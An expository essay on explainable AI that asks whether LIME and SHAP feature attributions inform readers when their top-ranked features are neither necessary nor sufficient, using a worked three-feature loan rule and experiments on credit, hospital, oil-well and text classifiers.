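# Whether a feature explanation can be informative when the feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for the decision

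## What it means for a feature to be necessary or sufficient for a decision

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A bank's classifier might take a loan applicant's age, income and savings and return "approve" or "refuse", while a hospital's might take a brain scan and return "tumour" or "no tumour". Each input variable, such as an age, a word in an email or a single pixel, is called a feature. Modern classifiers usually learn their rules from data, and the rules are often so large that nobody, including the engineers who trained the model, can tell from them why a case got its label. The field of explainable AI builds tools for this problem. Many of them give local explanations, which account for one decision, such as the refusal of one applicant, rather than the model's overall behaviour.

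Feature attribution, a popular kind of local explanation, gives each feature a score for its importance to the decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate this with a classifier that predicts flu. The explanation shows the doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed the other widely used method, SHAP, which starts from the model's average output, adds the feature values one at a time, and records how much each one changes the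 expected output. Because that change can depend on which features were added earlier, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

A counterfactual example is a changed version of the input that receives a different decision. A standard example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A lender refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. Counterfactual methods usually search for the smallest change that would change the decision. They need a definition of "smallest" because features are measured on scales that can't be directly compared, as *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) discusses.

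An importance score does not specify what the feature is important for. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), who study classifiers used in oil and gas exploration, note in *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* that LIME and SHAP can rank the same features quite differently for the same decision, because each method defines "important" differently. Necessity and sufficiency are older concepts with more definite meanings. Anyone who can change a classifier's input and observe its output can test for them, and researchers have used them to check attributions.

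### Necessity and sufficiency as yes-or-no properties

In ordinary use, a condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if the result must occur with it. Chowdhury and colleagues give the examples of air, which is necessary for human life, and of being a mammal, which is sufficient for having a spine. A condition can have either property without the other, since air alone does not keep anyone alive and many animals with spines are not mammals.

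A feature is necessary for a classifier's decision if a change to that feature alone changes the decision. Writers on causation call such a feature a but-for cause, because the decision would have been different but for that feature's value. Every necessary feature therefore has a counterfactual example that differs from the original only in that feature.

A set of feature values is sufficient if it keeps the decision the same whatever values the other features take, and a single feature is sufficient if it does this alone. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so the interesting sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) gives the example of Susan, a patient classified as susceptible to a disease. Her age (55 or over) and blood type (A) form a minimal sufficient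 set, so the classifier makes the same decision for any patient who shares both.

These definitions concern only the model, so they do not cover whether blood type affects Susan's actual health. In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat the inputs as the causes, the model's output as the effect, and feeding the model a different input as the intervention. The simplest versions also assume that each feature can vary independently of the rest, as Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) state in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. For example, one can enter a higher income on the form without changing the savings, even if few real applicants have that combination.

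Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues also supply a classifier small enough to check by hand. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, each of them 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 when

0.4·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.1·x3 ≥ 0.5

and 0 otherwise. Since x2 and x3 contribute at most 0.2 between them, an output of 1 requires x1 = 1. Since x1 contributes only 0.4, it also requires at least one of the other two. The rule amounts to "x1 and (x2 or x3)". It may help to picture a lender who insists on a steady income (x1) and, on top of that, wants either a guarantor (x2) or a deposit (x3).

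For the input (1, 1, 1), an applicant with all three features, the sum is 0.6 and the output is 1. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and changes the output to 0, so x1 is necessary. Setting x2 to 0 lowers the sum to 0.5, which still reaches the threshold, so x2 is not necessary. By symmetry, neither is x3. Setting both x2 and x3 to 0 lowers the sum to 0.4 and changes the output to 0, so the pair {x2, x3} is necessary as a set although neither member is necessary on its own.

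No single feature is sufficient for the output. x1 = 1 does not guarantee it, because the output fails when x2 and x3 are both 0, and x2 = 1 does not produce it whenever x1 is 0. The set {x1, x2} is sufficient because 0.4 and 0.1 add up to 0.5 whatever the value of x3, and it is minimal because neither member is sufficient alone. The set {x1, x3} is minimal and sufficient for the same reason.

Chen and colleagues distinguish causes that are sufficient but unnecessary, necessary but insufficient, or both necessary and sufficient. At (1, 1, 1), x1 is necessary but insufficient. The feature x2 fits none of these descriptions, but it belongs to a minimal sufficient set.

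### The scores α and β

A yes-or-no verdict at one input may not hold at another. At (1, 1, 0), where the applicant has an income and a guarantor but no deposit, x2 becomes necessary because the sum is exactly 0.5. (Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues mention only x1 = 1 as the condition under which x2 is a but-for cause, but the arithmetic also requires x3 = 0.) Strict sufficiency is very demanding, and Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues consider explanations that meet the conditions of both necessity and sufficiency everywhere impractical for most realistic models. They instead use partial explanations, an idea from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which meet these conditions in some contexts but not all.

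A context is one setting of the features. For an image classifier, it amounts to one possible image, as Chockler and Halpern (2024) explain in *Explaining Image Classifiers*. Two numbers measure how often the conditions hold.

For the necessity score α, take only the contexts that share the feature value and the decision under study, and find the share of them in which the feature was necessary:

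α = Pr( changing x from a to a′ makes y ≠ y* | x = a and y = y* )

Here x is the feature, a its value, a′ a different value, y the output and y* the decision under study. For the sufficiency score β, take all the contexts, set the feature to a in every one of them, and find the share that now come out as y*:

β = Pr( y = y* | x ← a )

The arrow means that someone sets the value rather than observing it. In both formulas, x can also stand for a set of features. Chockler and Halpern work out the set version of α, in which a context counts if some change to the values in the set flips the output. This α counts only but-for causes; Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues also give a looser version based on actual causation, which allows for backup causes. Other papers, including *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021), use the same names for different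 formulas.

Three two-valued features give eight contexts. Treat them as equally likely.

| Context (x1, x2, x3) | Sum | Output | x1 = 1 necessary for output 1? | x2 = 1 necessary for output 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | yes | no |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | yes | yes |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | yes | x2 is 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | output is 0 | output is 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.2 | 0 | output is 0 | output is 0 |
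| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | output is 0 | output is 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | output is 0 | output is 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | output is 0 | output is 0 |

Three contexts have x1 = 1 and output 1, and x1 is necessary in all of them, so its α is 1. Two contexts have x2 = 1 and output 1, and x2 is necessary in one of them, so its α is 0.5. Setting x1 to 1 everywhere makes the output 1 unless x2 and x3 are both 0, which happens in a quarter of the contexts, so β for x1 is 0.75. Setting x2 to 1 everywhere makes the output 1 exactly when x1 is 1, which happens in half of the contexts, so β for x2 is 0.5.

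A β of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing the base rate, which is how often the output is 1 across all contexts. Here it is 3/8, or 0.375. If the form had a fourth box that the rule ignored, fixing its value would leave the output at 1 in 0.375 of the contexts, and its α would be 0. Fixing x1 at 1 doubles the rate, and fixing x2 at 1 raises it by a third. One can also compare a feature's two possible values. The output is 1 in half of the contexts when x2 is 1 and in a quarter when x2 is 0, a difference of 0.25. For x1 the difference is 0.75. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues interpret LIME as an estimate of this kind of difference, taken over contexts near the input.

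| Feature or set, with every value at 1 | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {x1, x2} | 1 | 1 |
| {x2, x3} | 1 | 0.5 |
| a feature that the rule ignores | 0 | 0.375 |

The set {x1, x2} has an α and a β of 1. Its α is 1 because changing x1 always flips the output, so x1 alone has the same α. Adding x2 to x1 raises β from 0.75 to 1.

The two scores can also differ. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues give a second rule, in which x1 and x2 may take any value from 0 to 1 and the output is 1 when 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 ≥ 0.5. At the input (1, 1), LIME and SHAP assign much more importance to x1, which has the larger coefficient. Yet both features are necessary there, in the sense that some change to either one alone flips the output. Lowering x1 to 0.88 does so, as does lowering x2 to 0.49. But x1 is more sufficient. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely,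 fixing x1 at 1 yields an output of 1 in half of the contexts, while fixing x2 at 1 does so in only one ninth.

Large language models show a similar pattern. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to match clients with financial advisors and to name the three client details that had most influenced each choice. The researchers then changed one detail at a time to see whether the recommendation changed. In a separate test, they kept one detail and masked the other 17 to see whether the recommendation stayed the same. They ranked the named details by each test, and the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.18 and 0.35, depending on the model, where 1 would be full agreement. In a second task, rating the risk of prompts, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.87. The detail that can change a recommendation is therefore often not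 the one that best preserves it when the others are masked.

Many features score low on both necessity and sufficiency. In experiments on credit and income data, Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues found that these included features LIME and SHAP ranked near the top. At (1, 1, 1), x2 is an example simple enough to work out in full. Suppose the applicant with an income, a guarantor and a deposit gets her loan and is told that "x2 = 1 counted towards this". She would have got the loan without the guarantor, and if we knew only that she had a guarantor, her chance of getting it would be one half. The question is whether she has learned anything from the explanation.

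## Top-ranked features that score low on both tests

The feature x2 comes from an invented rule. The main evidence that real classifiers often produce such cases is from experiments by Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues on credit and income data.

### The experiment of 2021

The researchers used three public datasets. Adult-Income comes from a 1994 census, and the classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 from 8 features, such as age, education and weekly working hours. LendingClub covers loans made through a peer-to-peer lending company between 2007 and 2011, and the classifier uses 8 features to predict whether the borrower will repay. German-Credit has 20 features, and the classifier sorts bank customers into good and bad credit risks. The researchers drew 200 random test cases from each dataset and used LIME and SHAP to rank the features in each case.

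They then tested the ranked features with two programs that search for counterfactual examples. One was the method from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, usually called Wachter's method. The other, DiCE, looks for several counterfactuals at once and favours ones that differ from each other.

To measure necessity, the researchers allowed the program to change only one feature, which was the first, second or third in the ranking. They asked for between one and eight counterfactuals per case and counted how many the program found:

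necessity = (different counterfactuals found by changing only this feature) / (counterfactuals requested)

Requesting four counterfactuals for each of 200 cases makes a total of 800. If the program found 240 of them, the features at that rank would score 30%. For comparison, the researchers also let the program change all the features outside the top three at once.

To measure sufficiency, they did the reverse. They held the ranked feature at its original value and let the program change everything else:

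sufficiency = (share found when every feature may change) − (share found when this feature stays fixed)

If the program finds as many counterfactuals with the feature fixed as with it free to vary, the feature does nothing to preserve the decision and scores 0. These two scores stand in for α and β because calculating α directly would take too much computation. This substitution affects the results in ways discussed in the next section.

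The necessity scores were low. In German-Credit, no top-ranked feature scored above 50%, and many scored below 30%, while the features outside the top three together reached almost 100%. Adult-Income showed a similar but weaker pattern. This comparison is uneven, with one feature against seventeen in German-Credit, and Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues think the number of features probably explains the gap. (Pawar and colleagues compared sets of equal size in their tests of language models.) But the top features' own scores are low regardless of the comparison. In most of the German-Credit cases, the program could not change the decision by changing the feature that LIME or SHAP had ranked first.

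The top features did better together, as x2 and x3 do in the loan example. When the program could change all of the top three at once, necessity rose, but it stayed below 100% whenever the researchers asked for more than one counterfactual. The shortfall was largest in German-Credit.

Sufficiency scores were even lower. In Adult-Income and German-Credit, the program found nearly all the counterfactuals requested, up to eight per case, with one of the top three features held fixed. It found no more when every feature could change, so the scores were close to 0. Fixing all three together gave similarly low scores. Changing only the seventeen features outside LIME's top three could therefore still reverse a bank customer's credit rating.

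The dominant feature in the LendingClub data is the seven-level grade the company gives each loan, which already summarises the borrower's credit score and other factors. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of test cases and SHAP in 73%. When the researchers generated a single counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to reverse the decision. This necessity score fell as they generated more, and with DiCE the features outside the top three scored higher than the grade once there were more than four counterfactuals. Even the grade had a sufficiency score below 20% with DiCE. Wachter's method gave a higher figure when the researchers tried to generate several counterfactuals, but only because it often failed to find enough different ones.

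### What the rankings got right

The features that LIME and SHAP ranked higher were mostly more necessary, so the first feature could change the decision more often than the second, and the second more often than the third. The one exception was the second feature in LIME's ranking for Adult-Income, which was usually the person's education. The ranking therefore gives a reader some evidence about which of two features is more likely to change the decision, even when neither is very likely to.

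Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that LIME and SHAP measure something closer to sufficiency, so it is slightly surprising that the rankings in their experiment followed necessity instead. In two of the three datasets, the sufficiency scores were too close to 0 to show any order.

The rankings were less reliable further down the list. The researchers also ranked features by how often DiCE changed them to generate counterfactuals. In 98% of the German-Credit test cases, the top two features by this ranking were the number of existing credits the customer had at the bank and the number of people the customer had to support. LIME ranked them 13th and 18th, so a customer who saw only LIME's top three would not have learned about either.

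Under the two-feature rule from the previous section, 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 ≥ 0.5, both features are necessary at the input (1, 1), but SHAP can still give one of them a score of 0. SHAP uses baseline values for features it has not yet added. If the baseline is the median, 0.5 for both features, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. With x1 at 1 and x2 at its baseline, the sum is already 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, so raising x2 to 1 does not change the output.

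The baseline matters here. With the whole training set as the baseline, x2 gets 0.28 and x1 gets 0.69. The researchers used the median in their main experiment because the alternative was slow, and they acknowledge that this may have disadvantaged SHAP.

### Hospital admissions, spam and oil wells

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues repeated the tests on a larger problem, a neural network that predicts whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient. Of its 222 features, 200 record whether the patient has a particular complaint, 13 describe how severe the case is on arrival, and 9 are demographic, such as race, gender and religion. Using DiCE on 200 patients, the researchers again found sufficiency scores close to 0. When they requested one counterfactual, DiCE always found one, whichever of the top three features they held fixed. When they requested eight, it found 68% of them, whether or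 not they held a feature fixed. They expect top-ranked features to lack sufficiency in many datasets as the number of features grows.

Necessity still fell with rank for SHAP, but for LIME the third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as the first or second. In about 26% of cases, LIME ranked the Emergency Severity Index third. This is the triage nurse's rating of how serious the case is, and one would expect it to matter a good deal to whether the hospital admits someone. LIME and SHAP also disagreed much more than before, with almost no correlation between their importance scores.

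Watson and colleagues tested SHAP differently. For each k from 1 to 9, they took the k features that SHAP ranked highest and measured how sufficient they were as a set. They did this by overwriting those features in other cases with the input's values and recording how often the classifier then gave the input's decision. They compared SHAP's set with the best set of the same size found by their own method, LENS, which measures the sufficiency of every possible subset of features. They used 50 inputs from a version of the German credit data and 25 emails from a spam dataset, where the features were parts of the email such as the sender, subject line and first sentence. LENS's sets were more sufficient at every size.

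LENS was almost bound to do better in this comparison, because it searches for the most sufficient set and SHAP does not. The result therefore shows only that SHAP's top k features are often not the k features that best preserve the decision. Watson and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that LENS gives "more informative explanations than SHAP". They thereby treat sufficiency as the measure of how informative an explanation is.

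Chowdhury and colleagues examined whether importance, necessity and sufficiency rank features in the same order. Their data describe possible oil and gas drilling sites, mostly through experts' grades of seismic patterns that suggest hydrocarbons. They trained four kinds of classifier to predict whether a well at a site would succeed, then explained 101 test cases with LIME and SHAP. They scored necessity by varying one feature and counting how often the prediction changed. For sufficiency, they took cases with the opposite prediction, inserted the feature's value, and counted how often the prediction switched. They proposed that in a robust explanation, both scores should fall steadily from the top-ranked feature down.

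In two of the four classifiers, the second-ranked features were on average more necessary than the first-ranked ones, with both LIME and SHAP. Much of this may come from a single pair of features. *A Counterfactual Analysis of Interpretations in High Dimensional DHI Data* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for one classifier, SHAP ranked the same feature first in 71 cases and another feature second in 50. The paper gives each feature one overall necessity score and then averages these scores by rank, so two features that appear this often can reverse the order for the whole dataset.

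SHAP's rankings passed the sufficiency test in all four classifiers. The 2021 experiment might suggest the opposite, since necessity followed the ranking there and sufficiency was too low to do so. But the two teams measured sufficiency differently. DiCE searches for any combination of changes to the other features that will reverse the decision, and with many features it nearly always finds one. Inserting a value into existing cases is a less demanding test, and a feature can do well on it without guaranteeing the decision.

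### The argument from low scores to "uninformative"

These results suggest an argument against feature attribution. At its strongest, it runs as follows.

1. A feature attribution presents its top-ranked features to the reader as important to the decision.
2. Readers take "important" to mean that changing the feature would have changed the decision, or that the feature was enough to settle it.
3. For many top-ranked features, neither is true.
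4. So readers of these attributions come to believe something false about the decision.
5. An explanation that leaves its readers with a false belief about the very thing it was meant to explain does not inform them. It misleads them.

It follows that an attribution is uninformative, or worse, when its top features are neither necessary nor sufficient.

This argument applies even if LIME and SHAP calculate every score correctly, because it depends on what people take the scores to mean. In the loan example, the applicant hears that her guarantor counted towards the approval. She may wrongly conclude that she would have been refused without one, and go to some trouble to keep the guarantor for her next application. Or she may wrongly conclude that a guarantor is enough to get a loan, and advise a friend without a steady income to find one.

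The experiments support premise 3, at least for the word "many". Chockler and Halpern criticise the definition of explanation that the 2021 paper builds on, but the searches for counterfactuals do not rely on it. The experiments also show exceptions, such as the loan grade in LendingClub, which could usually change the decision by itself. Because 30% is an average, the top feature may also have been necessary in some cases, so the argument applies to particular decisions rather than to a whole method.

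Premise 2 is a claim about readers, and none of these experiments involved any, but there is some indirect evidence for it. Watson and colleagues quote a 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues, who point out that there is no standard way to turn Shapley values into a statement about what a model does, so developers rely on their own idea of what the values mean. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes pilot studies in which people used importance scores to answer questions about furniture prices. The instructions said a positive score meant that a measurement contributed to a high price. The researchers noticed that this wording influenced how people used the scores, and that someone could misread a positive score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more. They switched to a shorter description.

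People also seem to want explanations that tell them about changes. In focus groups for *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), a questionnaire about how well people understand a model's features, participants argued that people should know not only which features affected an outcome but also how changing a feature's value would affect the outcome. The researchers added two questions on this. But people can want this information without believing that an importance score provides it. It is still an open question how many readers interpret "important" as premise 2 says.

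There is better support for the claim that importance scores can mislead someone who does read them this way. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) uses small worked examples to argue that importance weights are "insufficient to communicate how features actually affect decisions", even when the weights explain the decision itself rather than the numerical score behind it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a more extreme example, a small decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is logically irrelevant to the prediction, meaning that it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. This is a worse failure than x2's, because x2 does belong to a minimal sufficient set.

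Such a mistake could mislead someone auditing the hospital classifier. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues point out that an auditor who used only LIME might consider the classifier fair, because LIME attributes more of the predictions to patients' complaints than to their demographic features. Yet DiCE and SHAP indicate that changing the demographic features can also alter a prediction. The auditor would have inferred from low importance that race or gender could not change the outcome, which is premise 2 in reverse.

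Premise 5 is the weakest part of the argument. An explanation can give a reader one false belief and several true ones. Someone who wrongly thinks that the top-ranked feature was decisive may still have learned that it was more likely to change the decision than the third-ranked one, and in the 2021 experiment that belief was usually correct. Necessity and sufficiency also may not cover everything that "important" could reasonably mean. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025) define both notions precisely in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* and argue that explanations of either type can give an incomplete picture of which features matter to a model.

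Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues, who ran the 2021 experiment, don't conclude that attributions are uninformative. Their conference poster has the heading "Top Features of LIME/SHAP are Neither Necessary Nor Sufficient", but in the text below it they say only that this is often so. In the paper, they conclude that looking at the top features alone isn't enough, because other features are sometimes more meaningful and may offer the person something to act on. They advise users to decide whether they need necessity or sufficiency before choosing a method. For an applicant who wants to reverse a refusal and needs to know which changes would work, they suggest providing a ranking based on counterfactuals alongside the usual one. They describe the disagreement between the two kinds of ranking as "not a critique to either method" and recommend using several methods together.

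## How the scoring procedure affects the scores

Two researchers can measure the "sufficiency" of the same feature in the same classifier and get 0.75 and 0 without either making a mistake, because each has to decide which changed inputs to try, what to replace a feature with, and how far the output must move to count as changed. Some low scores therefore come from the procedure rather than the classifier, and those scores can't support the argument that low scores make an explanation uninformative.

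### Searching for counterexamples

In the loan rule, x1 scores either 0.75 or 0, depending on the procedure. The 0.75 is its β, and sampling settings of x2 and x3 at random would give roughly the same value. DiCE and Wachter's method instead search for counterfactuals. With x1 fixed at 1, the only counterfactual is (1, 0, 0), and a good search finds it. If the researcher requests one counterfactual per case, the search succeeds whether or not x1 may change, so the search-based formula gives 1 − 1 = 0.

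Such a zero means only that the feature does not guarantee the decision. Suppose that nine in ten applicants have a guarantor and, independently, nine in ten have a deposit. If every applicant also had a steady income, 99% of them would get the loan. The search would still find (1, 0, 0) and return 0.

The sufficiency score also depends on how many counterfactuals the researcher requests. Five of the eight possible inputs have an output of 0, and only one of those has x1 = 1. If she requests four different counterfactuals, the program finds all four when every feature may change but only one when x1 is fixed, so the score rises to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If she requests eight, the program finds only five and one, and the score is 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5. Even a feature that the rule ignores can get a positive score this way. With a fourth, irrelevant box on the form, ten inputs have an output of 0 and five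 of those have the box ticked, so a request for eight gives the box a score of 8/8 − 5/8 = 0.375. German-Credit has far too many possible inputs for a request for eight to exhaust the counterfactuals, so its scores stayed near 0.

Searching has the opposite effect on necessity, because the program needs to find only one new value that changes the decision. Under the rule 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 ≥ 0.5, a search at (1, 1) finds both features necessary, while a random new value for x2 would change the output only half the time. But requesting several counterfactuals can cap the score. A two-valued feature has only one other value, so it can supply only one counterfactual. At (1, 1, 1), x1 would score 100% if the researcher requested one, 25% if she requested four and 12.5% if she requested eight, although its α is 1. The loan grade in LendingClub has seven levels, so it can supply at most six of the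 eight counterfactuals that Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues request, and its necessity can't exceed 75%. Part of the decline they report for the grade must come from this cap.

Comparing each top feature with "the rest" also favours "the rest" because it contains more features. Even if every feature in German-Credit had only two values, there would be 131,071 ways to change the seventeen features outside the top three and only one way to change a single top feature. A group can also score well without containing a strong feature, as {x2, x3} does in the loan rule. A fair comparison would be between the top feature and other single features, or between the top three and other sets of three.

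The Anchors method searches for feature sets that preserve the decision in at least a chosen share of samples. Sampling error can lead it to accept a set that falls short of this target. Watson and colleagues scored its explanations for 100 inputs from the German credit data with a target of 0.9, and 14% of the explanations missed it.

### The choice of contexts

Since α and β are shares of contexts, they also depend on which contexts one includes and how much weight each gets. In the example where nine in ten applicants have a guarantor and nine in ten have a deposit, β for x1 rises from 0.75 to 0.99 and α for x2 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the lender's rule is the same. α falls because the guarantor now matters only to the one applicant in ten who has no deposit.

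Many methods consider only a neighbourhood, meaning inputs close to the one under study. Take (1, 1, 1) and the three inputs that differ from it in one feature. Within this neighbourhood β is 1 for x1 and 0.75 for x2, both higher than before. The increase for x2 is misleading, because the output is already 1 in three of these four contexts and fixing x2 at 1 leaves that rate unchanged. In the full set of eight, fixing x2 at 1 raised the rate from 0.375 to 0.5.

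In *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) objected that the 2021 experiment had tested only the standard versions of the explanation methods and had compared only the top three features with the rest. They trained a linear classifier on each of three medical datasets, covering cervical cancer (24 features), heart disease (13) and diabetes (7), and built several neighbourhoods around each test case. Some neighbourhoods contained only inputs with the opposite classification, some only inputs with the same classification, and others a mixture. In one variant, they changed one feature at a time, then pairs, then larger sets, which kept most neighbours similar to the original. They then measured how well the rankings from SHAP, LIME and DiCE agreed with rankings by necessity and by sufficiency.

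SHAP did best when the neighbourhood contained only similar inputs with the opposite classification, and its correlation with sufficiency was then about 30% higher than standard SHAP's. LIME did best with equal numbers from both classes, which raised its correlation by 33%. DiCE's correlation rose by 150%. These gains are relative, so even a correlation that rose by 150% could still be modest. The researchers also used the same neighbourhood to produce the explanations and to calculate the scores, so some of the agreement may come from the shared data.

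A correlation between rankings does not depend on how high the scores are. A feature can rank first for necessity with a score of 0.1. The study gives good reason to think that a better neighbourhood improves the order of the features, but it does not show that the top features would become necessary or sufficient.

### Different formulas under the same names

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed definitions that also restrict the contexts, but according to what happened in them. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) explains them with a disease and an exposure that may cause it. The probability of necessity is the chance that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that exposure would have made a healthy, unexposed person ill.

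For a two-valued feature, Pearl's probability of necessity is the same as the but-for version of α. His probability of sufficiency differs from β because it counts only cases in which both the feature and the outcome were absent. In the loan rule, three contexts have both x2 = 0 and an output of 0: (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Setting x2 to 1 changes the output only in the first, so Pearl's value for x2 is 1/3, while β is 1/2. For a feature that the rule ignores, Pearl's value is 0, while β is 0.375. Pearl's version is easier to interpret in this respect, since a feature gets no credit for approvals that would have happened anyway.

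*Probabilities of Causation* also defines a joint probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the share of cases in which the outcome would occur with the feature but not without it. For x2 it is 1/4, because a guarantor changes the decision only for someone with an income and no deposit.

Watson and colleagues reverse the conditional probability for necessity, calculating the share of cases with the decision that had the feature. In the loan rule, two of the three approved inputs have x2 = 1, so x2 scores 2/3. They use this score mainly to measure how many of the routes to a decision a list of sufficient sets covers, and it suits that purpose. It can mislead as a score for a single feature, because half of the approved applicants would have ticked the irrelevant fourth box, giving it a score of 1/2.

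The following values treat all contexts in the loan rule as equally likely.

| Score | x1 = 1 | x2 = 1 | A feature that the rule ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Pearl's probability of sufficiency | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Search-based sufficiency, one counterfactual requested | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α (but-for version) and Pearl's probability of necessity | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Necessity as Watson and colleagues define it | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
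| Pearl's joint probability | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presents FANS, a method that applies Pearl's formulas to different events. The cause is perturbing a feature, and the effect is a change in the prediction. Its "sufficiency" is the probability that perturbing the feature changes the prediction, which is close to the necessity measured by α. Its "necessity" is the probability that perturbing the other features leaves the prediction unchanged, which is close to the sufficiency measured by β. Matching its scores by name with those of the 2021 experiment would therefore pair each score with the wrong one.

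FANS calculates each score in two stages. For sufficiency, it samples inputs near the original whose predictions don't change when the other features are perturbed, then perturbs the feature under study and counts how often the prediction changes. For necessity, it samples inputs whose predictions change when the feature under study is perturbed, then perturbs the other features and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The importance score is a weighted sum of the two, which equals Pearl's joint probability for these events.

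Because FANS uses neighbouring inputs, it can distinguish features that a test at a single input can't. Chen, Cai and colleagues give the example of a rule that outputs 1 when x1 − x2 > 1. At (1, 1, 1), replacing x1, x2 or x3 with 0 doesn't change the output, so existing methods may give x1 and x3 the same score of 0, although the rule never uses x3. Changing x1 does change the output at some nearby inputs, so FANS can give x1 a positive score.

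FANS replaces a chosen feature with a probability of only one half in each perturbation, so a single feature whose replacement always changed the prediction would get a sufficiency of about 0.5. FANS also counts any change in the output larger than faint random noise would cause, even if the label stays the same.

### Changed labels and changed probabilities

Researchers who work on text often measure changes in the model's confidence instead of counting changed decisions. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets for testing explanations, defined two scores of this kind. Both use the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted:

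comprehensiveness = (probability with the full text) − (probability without the selected words)

sufficiency = (probability with the full text) − (probability with the selected words alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence fell when the selected words were removed. For this version of sufficiency, a low score is good because it means that the selected words alone preserve the model's confidence.

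These scores can show that a feature matters even when removing it leaves the label unchanged. Suppose a classifier gives approval a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.60 when the guarantor is removed from the form. The applicant still gets the loan, so the guarantor is not necessary, but its comprehensiveness is 0.35. The loan rule has no probabilities, but the sum behind its decision can also fall without changing the decision. At (1, 1, 1), removing x2 lowers the sum to exactly the threshold.

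DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by importance, removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, and averaged the drop in the model's predicted probability. They repeated this with random rankings, removing the same number of words each time. On film reviews, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for random words. On a fact-checking dataset, the figures were 0.212 and 0.034. LIME's advantage nearly disappeared on the two datasets with the longest texts, where the models also performed poorly.

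LIME had therefore found words that mattered more to these models than random words did. A drop of 0.2 would leave the label unchanged for many confident predictions, and a test that counted only changed labels would miss the words' effect in those cases.

### Unnatural inputs

Testing a word means deleting or replacing it, which may produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. The choice of replacement can determine the result. Watson and colleagues examined a classifier that wrongly labelled the words "read book forget movie" as a positive review. The classifier also gave a positive prediction for the usual unknown-word placeholder, so replacing words with it would have been a poor test of what made the review positive. Watson and colleagues used the word "plate" instead, and found that changing "read", "forget" or "movie" to "plate" made the prediction negative. Those three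 words together were sufficient for the positive prediction. Anchors, which perturbs text differently, returned a set of only two words.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing a word: deleting it, replacing it with a mask symbol, setting its numerical representation to zero, blocking the model's attention to it, and averaging over likely substitutes. They trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, with ten random starting points for each, and used each method to remove the same randomly selected words. Blocking attention and using the mask symbol reduced accuracy the least. On one sentiment dataset, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zeroed representations than with the mask symbol.

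Hase and colleagues worry that a model's response to a symbol absent from its training data depends heavily on its random starting weights and the designers' choices, because the model has learned nothing about that symbol. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. To address this, the researchers added to each training batch a second copy of every example with most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words.

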